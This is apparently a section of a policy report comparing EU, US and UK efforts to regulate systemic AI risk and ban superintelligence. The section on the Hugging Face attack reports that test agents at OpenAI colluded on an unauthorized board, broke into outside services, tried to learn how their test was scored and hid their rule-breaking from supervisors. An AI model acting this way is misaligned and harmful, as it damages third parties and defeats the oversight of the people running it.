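| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN threats; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Providers must consider privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse images |
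| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN threats; manipulation; loss of control | Optional, and now including discrimination |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN threats; manipulation; loss of control | Providers must look for them, then decide which count as systemic |

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a history of the Code for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) mistakenly place the demotion of discrimination in the second draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. People worried about superintelligence also lost something in that draft. Many of them see automated AI research as the point of greatest danger, and it became an example under loss of oversight instead of a separate entry.

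Being on the main list mattered because of the duties attached to it. In the third draft, providers had to define levels of severity for each listed risk, including a level they would not accept. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), compares this to making companies draw red lines. CDT pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a provider had identified, so if a company left out discrimination, no outside assessor would check the omission.

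Some critics had objected to the list before discrimination was removed from it. CDT (2024) made the distraction argument in its comments on the first draft, writing that the list seemed to favor "catastrophic" and "existential" risks. It saw little evidence that current models made cyberattacks or CBRN weapons much more dangerous than existing technology did, and thought that providers with limited capacity should focus on more concrete harms.

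Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) went further. The company thought cyberattacks were the only risk concrete enough to measure and wanted the other three moved to the optional list. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard, and argued that small open-source developers could not prove they had guarded against a risk scientists did not know how to test for. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The break-in makes the science-fiction remark look dated, but small developers still have a fair complaint about the cost of testing.

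### Why discrimination came off the list

The drafters' main reason was legal. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition excludes dangers that weaker models pose to the same degree. A model's help with designing a pathogen becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable, but even a small, crude model can discriminate against job applicants.

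CDT replied that a model's reach matters as well as its capability, because one biased model may underlie thousands of products. It also addressed the drafters' focus on capability by citing research on African American English, in which larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Research on one dialect cannot show that discrimination always grows with capability, but it is a good reason to require providers to check whether it does.

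The drafters also thought these risks were better addressed by other laws, including the EU's data protection and platform laws and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems. CDT found gaps in each. The platform law's risk assessments apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly bind companies that build products on top of a model, and those companies may be unable to fix a bias in the model itself.

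A third reason was convenience. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, quotes an explanation accompanying the draft that the aim was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material. Those frameworks focused mainly on severe misuse and autonomous AI.

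Concern about catastrophe most plausibly displaced concern about rights because companies had already written policies about the dangers that safety researchers discussed most, and drafters treated those policies as a sensible starting point. Nobody had to argue that extinction was more important than discrimination. This is an inference, however, and ordinary pressure to ask less of companies would have had a similar effect. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that one participant at a March 2025 workshop described a need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

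Torchio and Goodger report that companies threatened not to sign, US officials tried to influence the text, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry had privileged access to the Commission. Experts in the working groups said that the process became less transparent around the time of the third draft.

### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to express "great concern" (Bertuzzi, 2025). The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states under Spain's presidency of the Council, and seven current or former members of the European Parliament from the center-right, socialist, liberal and Green groups. They said that making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary "was never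 the intention" of the deal. They asked Virkkunen to reject any Code that did not require providers to assess those risks.

The negotiators argued that the drafters had confused which models are powerful or widespread enough to fall under the strictest rules with which harms their providers must then assess. A model can fall under those rules because of its reach as well as its capabilities, and the negotiators thought its provider should then assess every kind of systemic harm, including harm to rights.

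Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues illustrated the problem with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By its developer's account, R1 took too little computing power to train to be covered automatically. The AI Office could still bring it under the rules because so many people used it. Under the third draft, a model covered because of its popularity would face compulsory checks only for dangers that come from exceptional capability, and it is hard to see why legislators would want that.

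The drafters' reading nonetheless had support in the law, because the definition the negotiators had agreed included the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The negotiators' recollection of what they meant does not change the text. The Act's recitals mention harmful bias, discrimination and privacy, which helps the negotiators' case, but the definition is in an article, and recitals are not binding.

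The letter also overstated the change. Its signatories wrote that assessing risks to democracy had become entirely voluntary, but harmful manipulation was still on the compulsory list. The second draft had defined this risk to include large-scale election interference, and the final text links it to democratic processes. The losses were clearer for discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images.

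None of the eight asked the drafters to remove loss of control from the list. They included Axel Voss, rapporteur of the 2022 report that called superintelligence hypothetical, and Brando Benifei, who a year later spoke at PauseAI's event. The eight disagreed with the drafters because they wanted rights added to the list, a demand that people with quite different views of superintelligence could make together.

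The joint letter shows the same alliance among campaigners. Its signatories included the digital rights groups as well as The Future Society and Pour Demain, two policy organizations that also work on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories named loss of control as a risk the Code covered and objected that rights lacked the same standing. Torchio and Goodger, who want discrimination added to the Code's list of systemic risks, thanked experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, for contributing to their paper.

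### What the final text kept

In July Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, abolished the optional list. Under the final text, a provider must carry out two tasks:

- It must list risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then decide which of them are systemic. The examples it must draw on include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and sexual abuse images.
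- It must always treat the four risks on the main list as systemic.

Companies therefore had to start looking for risks to rights, but they did not automatically have to assess them, as they still did with loss of control. The difference matters because an appendix kept the drafters' legal test, under which a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. A company could list discrimination, conclude that weaker models discriminate too, and take it no further. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning, which it could hardly have done when the whole subject was optional.

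The final version still treats four systemic risks differently from the rest, although Torchio and Goodger write that it no longer distinguishes between them. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the four as risks that providers "must always assess". No rights risk has that status, although manipulation, one of the four, overlaps with several. The final version is still considerably better for rights advocates than the March draft.

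The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and AI that creates or improves other AI among the possible causes. These are the main ideas in the literature on superintelligence, but the entry mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. The Code's list of tendencies that can lead to systemic risk includes "discriminatory bias" and "lawlessness" alongside "power-seeking", so a safety team working through it has to consider both sets of concerns.

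IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports Benifei's view that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that providers had also "obtained important concessions". Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* quotes him and the Irish member Michael McNamara welcoming a "first level of protection". In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video, was less pleased because it thought private companies' interests had come before civil society's requests.

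People concerned about loss of control did not get everything they wanted either. Torchio and Goodger regret that the final text dropped protections for whistleblowers, and that a company does not have to give regulators its full report until it releases a model. An employee who notices a model evading supervision needs protection as much as one who notices racial bias, and a company might use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. These omissions are easier to explain by pressure from companies than by a victory for people worried about extinction.

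Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction argument by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether, even if so, it would draw attention away from present harms. In the Code, the effect exists, since discrimination lost its place while loss of control kept its own. The evidence that talk of existential risk caused this is much weaker. The drafters gave legal and practical reasons, companies wanted fewer duties of every kind, and the legislators who protested were those who had brought general-purpose models into the AI Act.

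### The AI Omnibus of 2026

The EU then postponed the rules that the drafters had relied on to protect individuals. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Providers must check their data for bias, and some users must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on the largest models, which have applied since August 2025.

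This weakens the case for leaving discrimination off the Code's compulsory list. In March 2025 the drafters could say the rest of the Act would deal with it. By the summer of 2026 a model provider could decide that discrimination was not a systemic risk, while a company using the model to screen job applicants had more than a year before the high-risk rules applied. Data protection and equality law still covered the applicants, but only the Act's new safeguards required checks designed for AI.

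The delay has a good explanation unrelated to extinction. Torchio and Goodger write that the Commission left the technical standards for high-risk systems to two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which could take up to three years to write them. Companies would have had to obey the rules without knowing what standards they had to meet. In May 2025 a press report claimed that the Commission was considering pausing the Act, and it later emerged that officials had contemplated a pause only if there were problems with the standards.

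Competitiveness is a second cause, and Mario Draghi had called for a pause in the high-risk rules on those grounds. In April 2025 the EU also used a "stop-the-clock" measure to delay rules on companies' sustainability reports and on human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. No one had suggested that attention to superintelligence caused that delay, so a general wish to reduce the burden on business was evidently enough to postpone a law that protects rights.

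Only the Act's high-risk rules were delayed, apparently because the standards for them were missing. The general-purpose rules had the Code to stand in for standards, but the high-risk rules had no equivalent. Competitiveness alone does not explain the difference, because the largest AI companies also wanted lighter rules. Alarm about powerful models may have contributed indirectly, by helping to put the general-purpose rules into the Act in 2023.

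### Alliance in the US Senate

In the United States the two sets of concerns have more often appeared in the same document, partly because Congress has passed so little that nobody has had to choose between them. On 8 November 2023 the philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh told the Senate's homeland security committee that AI threatened people's capacity for self-government. She argued in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (Vallor, 2023) that democracies have not yet brought AI under legal control, so it exercises power over people who have no say in it. She also argued that AI weakens people's confidence in their ability to reason and decide for themselves, which makes them less willing to govern at all.

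Vallor illustrated the second danger with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which Americans have handed their votes to a supercomputer that even its designers cannot fully understand. They give up control because the computer seems to know what they want better than they do, not because a hostile machine takes it from them. Viewed this way, losing control of AI is a question of political rights, and it could happen with systems far short of superintelligence.

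Vallor criticized the companies that warned about extinction. She noted that several had cut the teams working on ethics and present harms, then sought government and philanthropic money to study the unknown dangers of future models. Some of their leaders also warned that regulation would slow this work. She compared their offer to one that John Locke mocked in 1689, in which people protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by lions".

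Yet her remedy resembled what many campaigners concerned about extinction from AI want. She called for binding, enforceable rules, asking why anyone would let a carmaker test driverless cars on public roads with fewer checks than a drug company needs to sell a heart drug. She blamed Congress more than the companies, comparing it to the owner of an unleashed dog that chases a child on a bicycle. A senator could accept all of this without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

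The data center bill of March 2026 combined the concerns more deliberately. Bernie Sanders had proposed a moratorium on new data centers in his February speech, and his draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions. One condition is that the government approve AI products before release, to ensure they do not threaten working families' wellbeing, "privacy and civil rights, and the future of humanity". Others concern job losses, electricity bills, the climate, union labor and local communities' right to refuse a data center.

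The bill's opening findings quote ten executives and scientists or describe their plans. Six of the ten entries are largely about machines replacing workers. One cites Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's prediction of constant surveillance, and another repeats Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. A second set of findings lists calls to slow down or regulate AI, including the pause letter and the statement against superintelligence.

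The bill's urgency comes partly from the fear of extinction, but most of its detail comes from labor and environmental concerns. It specifies prevailing wages and registered apprenticeships but has no test for whether a product threatens the future of humanity. Congress could meet every condition in the bill without prohibiting superintelligence, as long as a regulator approved each product before release. The alliance works because a halt to data centers would serve all its members, though they want it for very different reasons. It might not survive if Congress offered workers a share of the profits and let construction continue.

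The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. That clause addresses the objection that a moratorium would move the work abroad, but only for countries that depend on American chips.

### Experiments on the public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the displacement claim on the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes their three preregistered online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how much various dangers worried them.

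In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern, so that alarm about one risk reduces concern about others. The sample was large, and because the researchers assigned the headlines, differences between groups can be attributed to what people read.

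A survey respondent can call every danger very worrying, but legislators have to choose, because a committee can hold only so many hearings and a drafter can list only so many risks. Samwald, Bengio and Schaake could have been deeply concerned about discrimination and still left it off the compulsory list. Legislators also hear the same warnings for years from lobbyists, advisers and colleagues, and an online survey that shows people a few headlines does not reproduce that. Even if extinction stories never reduce anyone's concern for present harms, they could still change which issues get a meeting or a clause.

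Public opinion may still limit how far talk of extinction distracts elected members from immediate harms. If voters continue to worry more about those harms, a member who talks only about extinction takes a risk. That fits the House of Commons debate of December 2025, where MPs moved quickly from extinction to eating disorders and sign language. A better test would compare how often the same members raised discrimination or privacy before and after they first spoke about extinction, but nobody appears to have published one.

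## Bills that would ban superintelligence, and the trouble of defining it

Unlike a speech warning about superintelligence, a bill that would send people to prison for building it needs a definition that a court can apply. Three bills have attempted one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the first in September 2025, but it would only make developers submit to testing. A year later, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in Washington and the Labour MP Alex Sobel in London proposed outright bans in the same month. None of the three has passed.

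### Three definitions

Hawley and Blumenthal's text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sets three conditions. An AI counts as superintelligence only if it meets all of them, or if someone could easily modify it to do so:

- It can work by itself for long periods, in open-ended environments, toward broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
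- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with unprecedented risks to humanity.

The third condition makes loss of control part of the definition, so a highly intelligent system that could never escape supervision would not count. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" leave much room for legal dispute, but that hardly matters in this bill because no penalty depends on the definition. The Energy Department would use it only to know what to look out for.

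Sanders and Casar proposed banning any system that met either of two tests. According to the summary that Senator Bernie Sanders's office released on 3 September 2026, the first test covered systems that "match or exceed" people at a wide range of mental tasks. The second covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The full text followed on 23 September, and the first test seems to have become narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that "beats" human performance in most domains. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the Associated Press story, uses "exceeds". If the reporters paraphrased accurately, the sponsors dropped "match", and a system only as capable as people, which is what AGI usually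 means, would no longer meet the first test.

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, not by comparing machines with people. ControlAI wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage UK security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quoted the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced, though other clauses may differ from the draft.

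This wording avoids the dispute over definition and feasibility that ministers cite in Hansard when peers ask about superintelligence. Under Sobel's definition, a prosecutor would not have to prove that a machine was more intelligent than any person. But the definition could also cover systems few people would call superintelligent. For example, it might cover a specialized hacking program that could shut down police communications across the country, even if the program could do nothing else.

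The table compares how the bills would work. The Sobel column follows ControlAI's draft.

| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Either test of superintelligence; for the pause, training with 10²⁵ operations or more | Ability to overcome the state's authorities, or work on listed "precursors" |
| Prohibition | Releasing a system without taking part in federal testing | Building or deploying superintelligence, permanently; developing advanced AI, until rules exist | Building, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research |
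| Regulator | Department of Energy | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Home Secretary |
| Penalty | A fine of at least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Up to life in prison; for companies, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Treaty clause | None | The new department must work with the State Department toward international bans | The government must seek a worldwide prohibition |

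An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training a model, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

### Catching superintelligence before anyone builds it

A developer cannot be sure before training a system whether it will surpass people. Both bans would order the destruction of any superintelligence, but the harm might be done before a court could examine one. A system that met Sobel's definition could also, by that definition, resist police enforcing the order. The drafters therefore rely on earlier signs.

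Sanders and Casar base their threshold on the amount of training computation, as the EU's AI Act does. Stan reports that work on any system above it would stop at once and resume only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with officials sympathetic to AI. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

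Casar also pointed out a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign for the department to watch. If every characteristic on the list were banned, the ban on deception would probably be the widest, since current chatbots can already write convincing lies.

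ControlAI's draft has three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources.** These are measurable inputs such as computing power. The largest suppliers would have to keep a register of customers, recording how much each one used and why.
- **Skills.** The four skills are breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only when a system can exercise them without meaningful human direction.
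- **Accelerants.** The only one named is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems.

Under the draft, anyone who sets out to materially improve one of the four skills is helping to develop superintelligence. The maximum sentence is life, and a beneficial purpose is no defense. A London laboratory that trained a model to autonomously find security holes in hospital networks could therefore commit the most serious offense in the bill. Some defensive research of this kind is valuable, so Parliament would probably want to exempt it.

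The rule on automated research applies only when an AI system shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. A company could comply by having people sign off before each of these stages, although Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony suggests that such approval might mean little if those people relied on AI to explain what they were approving.

The draft makes it an offense to ignore the Home Secretary's rules on keeping precursor skills out of training data, but the clause that sets the penalty refers to the wrong subsection, an error a committee could easily correct. The draft also leaves out work done wholly abroad, where American and Chinese companies do most of theirs.

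Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would ban only untested releases, so it needs less foresight. Developers above its threshold would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. The Energy Department would estimate how likely each system was to reach superintelligence. If that seemed likely, it would propose options "including potential nationalization", so Congress could end up considering public ownership of the leading laboratories.

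### Is GPT-6.2 Astra superintelligent?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows how the sponsors' first wording, "match or exceed human cognitive performance", might work in court. As evidence that the model matches people, a prosecutor could start with ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every one of its environments and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later Astra scored 100%, a result that ARC Prize verified and that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

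OpenAI's lawyers would reply that this run used a setup adapted to the company's own models, and that Astra falls short of people on the standard setup, where it scored 70.3%. But the sponsors also covered systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach human level. The prosecutor could argue that changing the setup is an easy modification, in which case the two scores would be consistent and the lower one would be evidence for the prosecution.

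Better evidence for the defense comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which the research group Epoch AI published on 17 November. Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch also found that the models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

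That would persuade many jurors, but Epoch compared the models with its own professionals, and most adults given the same research tasks would probably score below 65%. Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary whether "human" means a typical person, a trained specialist or the best person alive. Astra may well pass the test if it is compared with a typical person, but it fails if it is compared with Epoch's staff. The Future of Life Institute's statement sets the highest bar because it uses all humans as the comparison, and Astra is not close to meeting it.

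The breadth requirement is just as uncertain. ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of reasoning, and Epoch's tasks come from one small research organization. Neither amounts to "a broad range of domains", and the summary does not specify how many domains are enough or who would choose them, so each side could propose its own list.

The defense would also have to explain a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios reported that, on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, he said the company's new model, an earlier version of Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that matches human abilities, so a prosecutor could read the remark to the jury.

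Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" helps the defendant a good deal. Brockman's remark would matter less, and so would the perfect score, because a machine can match people but not surpass them on a test they can already solve completely. The outcome would still depend on which people the machine is compared with. Astra would probably lose to Epoch's researchers but beat a typical person at many tasks.

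The other two definitions would be harder to test in public. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's, someone would have to show that Astra could alter itself to escape oversight. Under Sobel's, the main witnesses would be security officials, who would be reluctant to explain in open court how a model might defeat the police.

### The Hugging Face attack as evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR. Axios reported that the agents were trying to get answers to an assignment, but METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. The agents told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and tried to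 hide it. MeriTalk reported that they also got into four other publicly available services.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar made this their main evidence. Their September press release, from Sanders's office, included some of the agents' messages, such as "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational". In August, Casar had led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said the companies left most of his questions unanswered. He called the breach an "unprecedented moment in the history of technology" and complained that neither Congress nor the president had added any protections in response, Common Dreams reported.

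Sobel treated the summer's events similarly. In an article for PoliticsHome, he wrote of an "early warning shot" and said there might not be many more. In the Commons on 8 September, he described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons.

The attack is good evidence that a company can lose control of its systems, but weak evidence that those systems surpass people. Nobody suggested that the agents were better than humans at most tasks, and the failure lay partly in OpenAI's own containment and monitoring. The attack therefore supports the clauses on precursors more than the ban on superintelligence itself. ControlAI's draft lists unauthorized access to computer systems as a precursor skill, and agents hiding their cheating is close to the deception on Casar's list. Ten months before the attack, Hawley and Blumenthal had defined a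 "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system that acts outside its intended scope or gets around oversight.

### What became of the bills

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The government had already refused to support it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported earlier that day that ministers were still open to narrower measures on national security.

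Three days later, on 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party signatories, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also asked Burnham to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

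The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than ControlAI's list of more than 125 parliamentarians, who signed a statement to ask only for binding regulation. If the letter's signatories came mostly from that list, somewhat more than half of the parliamentarians on it were willing to ask explicitly for a ban.

The second reading, at which MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. No newspaper or legal publication appears to have reported a debate or a vote that day. The Commons probably never reached the bill, because backbench bills share a few Fridays and those low on the list usually get no time. What happened next fits that explanation. On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to lead what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber, which would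 not be true if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. (The AI safety debate of December 2025 presumably took place in Westminster Hall, Parliament's second debating room.)

Lake planned to ask for binding rules and for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". That phrase describes what a machine does rather than how intelligent it is, so it is closer to Sobel's definition than to the American ones. Burnham had said that the UK was "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI, and Lake wanted him to use the G20 presidency to do so.

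The Sanders and Casar bill did not yet have a bill number when Roll Call reported on it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump opposed controls, and told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said he would rename AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, a usage that would extend the term to every chatbot if it caught on.

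Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has not advanced either. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill tracker, shows no action since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Part of the bill may survive in a draft law on children's safety and other AI issues, which, according to a summary by the Office of Sen. Blackburn, contains an Energy Department program with the same name and a similar purpose. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

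### Objections and replies

Some critics thought even the testing bill went too far. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledged that the Energy Department would get no power to regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was regulation in practice and "certain to morph" into more. This is a fair prediction, though the sponsors were open about the possibility. Their bill requires the department to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days and to consider licensing as one option. It also limits the testing program to seven years unless Congress renews it.

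The bans drew a similar complaint from people who share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar in Roll Call for taking superintelligence seriously, but thought "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar responded to general worries about overreach by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. How reassuring that is depends on the threshold, because a company could still sell a small model that reads X-rays but would have to stop work on a large general one that might find new drugs.

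Others would leave safety to the companies, or to voluntary guidelines like those in the rival Stop Rogue AI Act. Casar replied that letting firms act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right about aviation and medicine, but regulators in those fields can describe a crash or an unsafe drug much more precisely than anyone has described superintelligence.

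Axios also noted the charge that warnings of doom are another form of hype. The bill's endorsements are some evidence against this, because they came from AI company employees as well as outsiders. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Neither would obviously benefit from a law that could dissolve his employer. They may still be wrong, and a few signatures do not show what most of their colleagues think.

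The most common objection in Washington is that America would stop while China carried on. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, and that "we can do that again now". The comparison is reasonable as regards willingness to talk, but the 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and inspectors could check that. Sanders and Casar would have American diplomats seek a ban on machines that outperform people, while Sobel would have British diplomats seek a ban on machines that can overpower the state. The two allies would have to agree on which of these to prohibit before asking China to sign a treaty.

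## What reached enacted law

No bill to ban superintelligence has passed, but some of the vocabulary behind these bills is now in statutes. US federal law has defined "existential risk" since 2022 and has mentioned artificial general intelligence since 2025. California requires developers to report a "loss of control" that injures someone, and a recital of the EU's AI Act refers to problems of control and "human intent". The laws with the most dramatic language place the lightest duties on companies. The federal provisions on extinction and AGI require only that officials write reports, while the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models mention neither, but a company that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

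### Three texts of the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal was mainly a product safety law that sorted AI by use, which left no clear place for general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces how the text changed after ChatGPT appeared.

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that defined foundation models separately and gave more weight to fundamental rights. Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to Axel Voss, said the aim was to cover the whole chain of companies that build on a model. A developer would have to find a language bias, for example, before hundreds of products inherited it. The Parliament also wanted models to be more reliable, secure and better documented. These aims addressed the concerns of people who use AI products, not the risk of humanity losing control of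 AI.

France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted the Parliament's emphasis on rights that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and the Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The final Act replaced the categories of foundation models and generative AI with a single category, general-purpose models, divided into two tiers. The upper tier consists of models with "systemic risk", a term that Carey says entered the Act late in the drafting. Gstrein and colleagues thought the final requirements were somewhat looser than the Parliament's.

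### Systemic risk and the threshold of 10²⁵

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three tests. The risk must be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", the condition the Code of Practice's drafters relied on when they removed discrimination from their main list. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products other companies build on the model.

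Regulators took the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it usually means that one bank's failure could bring down others. Carey points out that the AI Act extends it to harm outside the system, such as damage to democracy. That breadth let people with very different fears agree on one clause. It also makes it hard to tell whether a company's risk assessment is sufficient, and Carey argues that legislators in effect left companies to decide what the risks are.

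High-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models, not against human ability, so the standard rises whenever a better model comes out, and a model can meet it while falling far short of people. Because capability is hard to measure before release, Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

In Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, legislators treat computing power as only "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do, not as a measure of danger. They expect officials to adjust the computing threshold as algorithms and chips improve. The count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the making of synthetic training data. A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk tier. The Commission can also designate a model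 that falls below the threshold, for example because at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use it.

Gstrein and colleagues suspected that legislators at some point stopped considering the technical details and wrote down whatever would let officials investigate the largest models. The criticism is fair, but a company can calculate the number before training starts, which is an advantage over every definition of superintelligence in the pending bills.

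### What providers must do

Article 53 gives the providers of all general-purpose models four duties:

- to publish a summary of the content they used for training;
- to have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- to give technical information to companies that build on the model;
- to give documentation to the authorities on request.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the last two unless their models pose systemic risk.

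Article 55 also requires upper-tier providers to evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattack. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, a law firm's copy of the recital, says companies should do the necessary testing, particularly before a model first goes on the market. Neither article requires a company to be able to shut a model down, or to get permission before training or releasing one.

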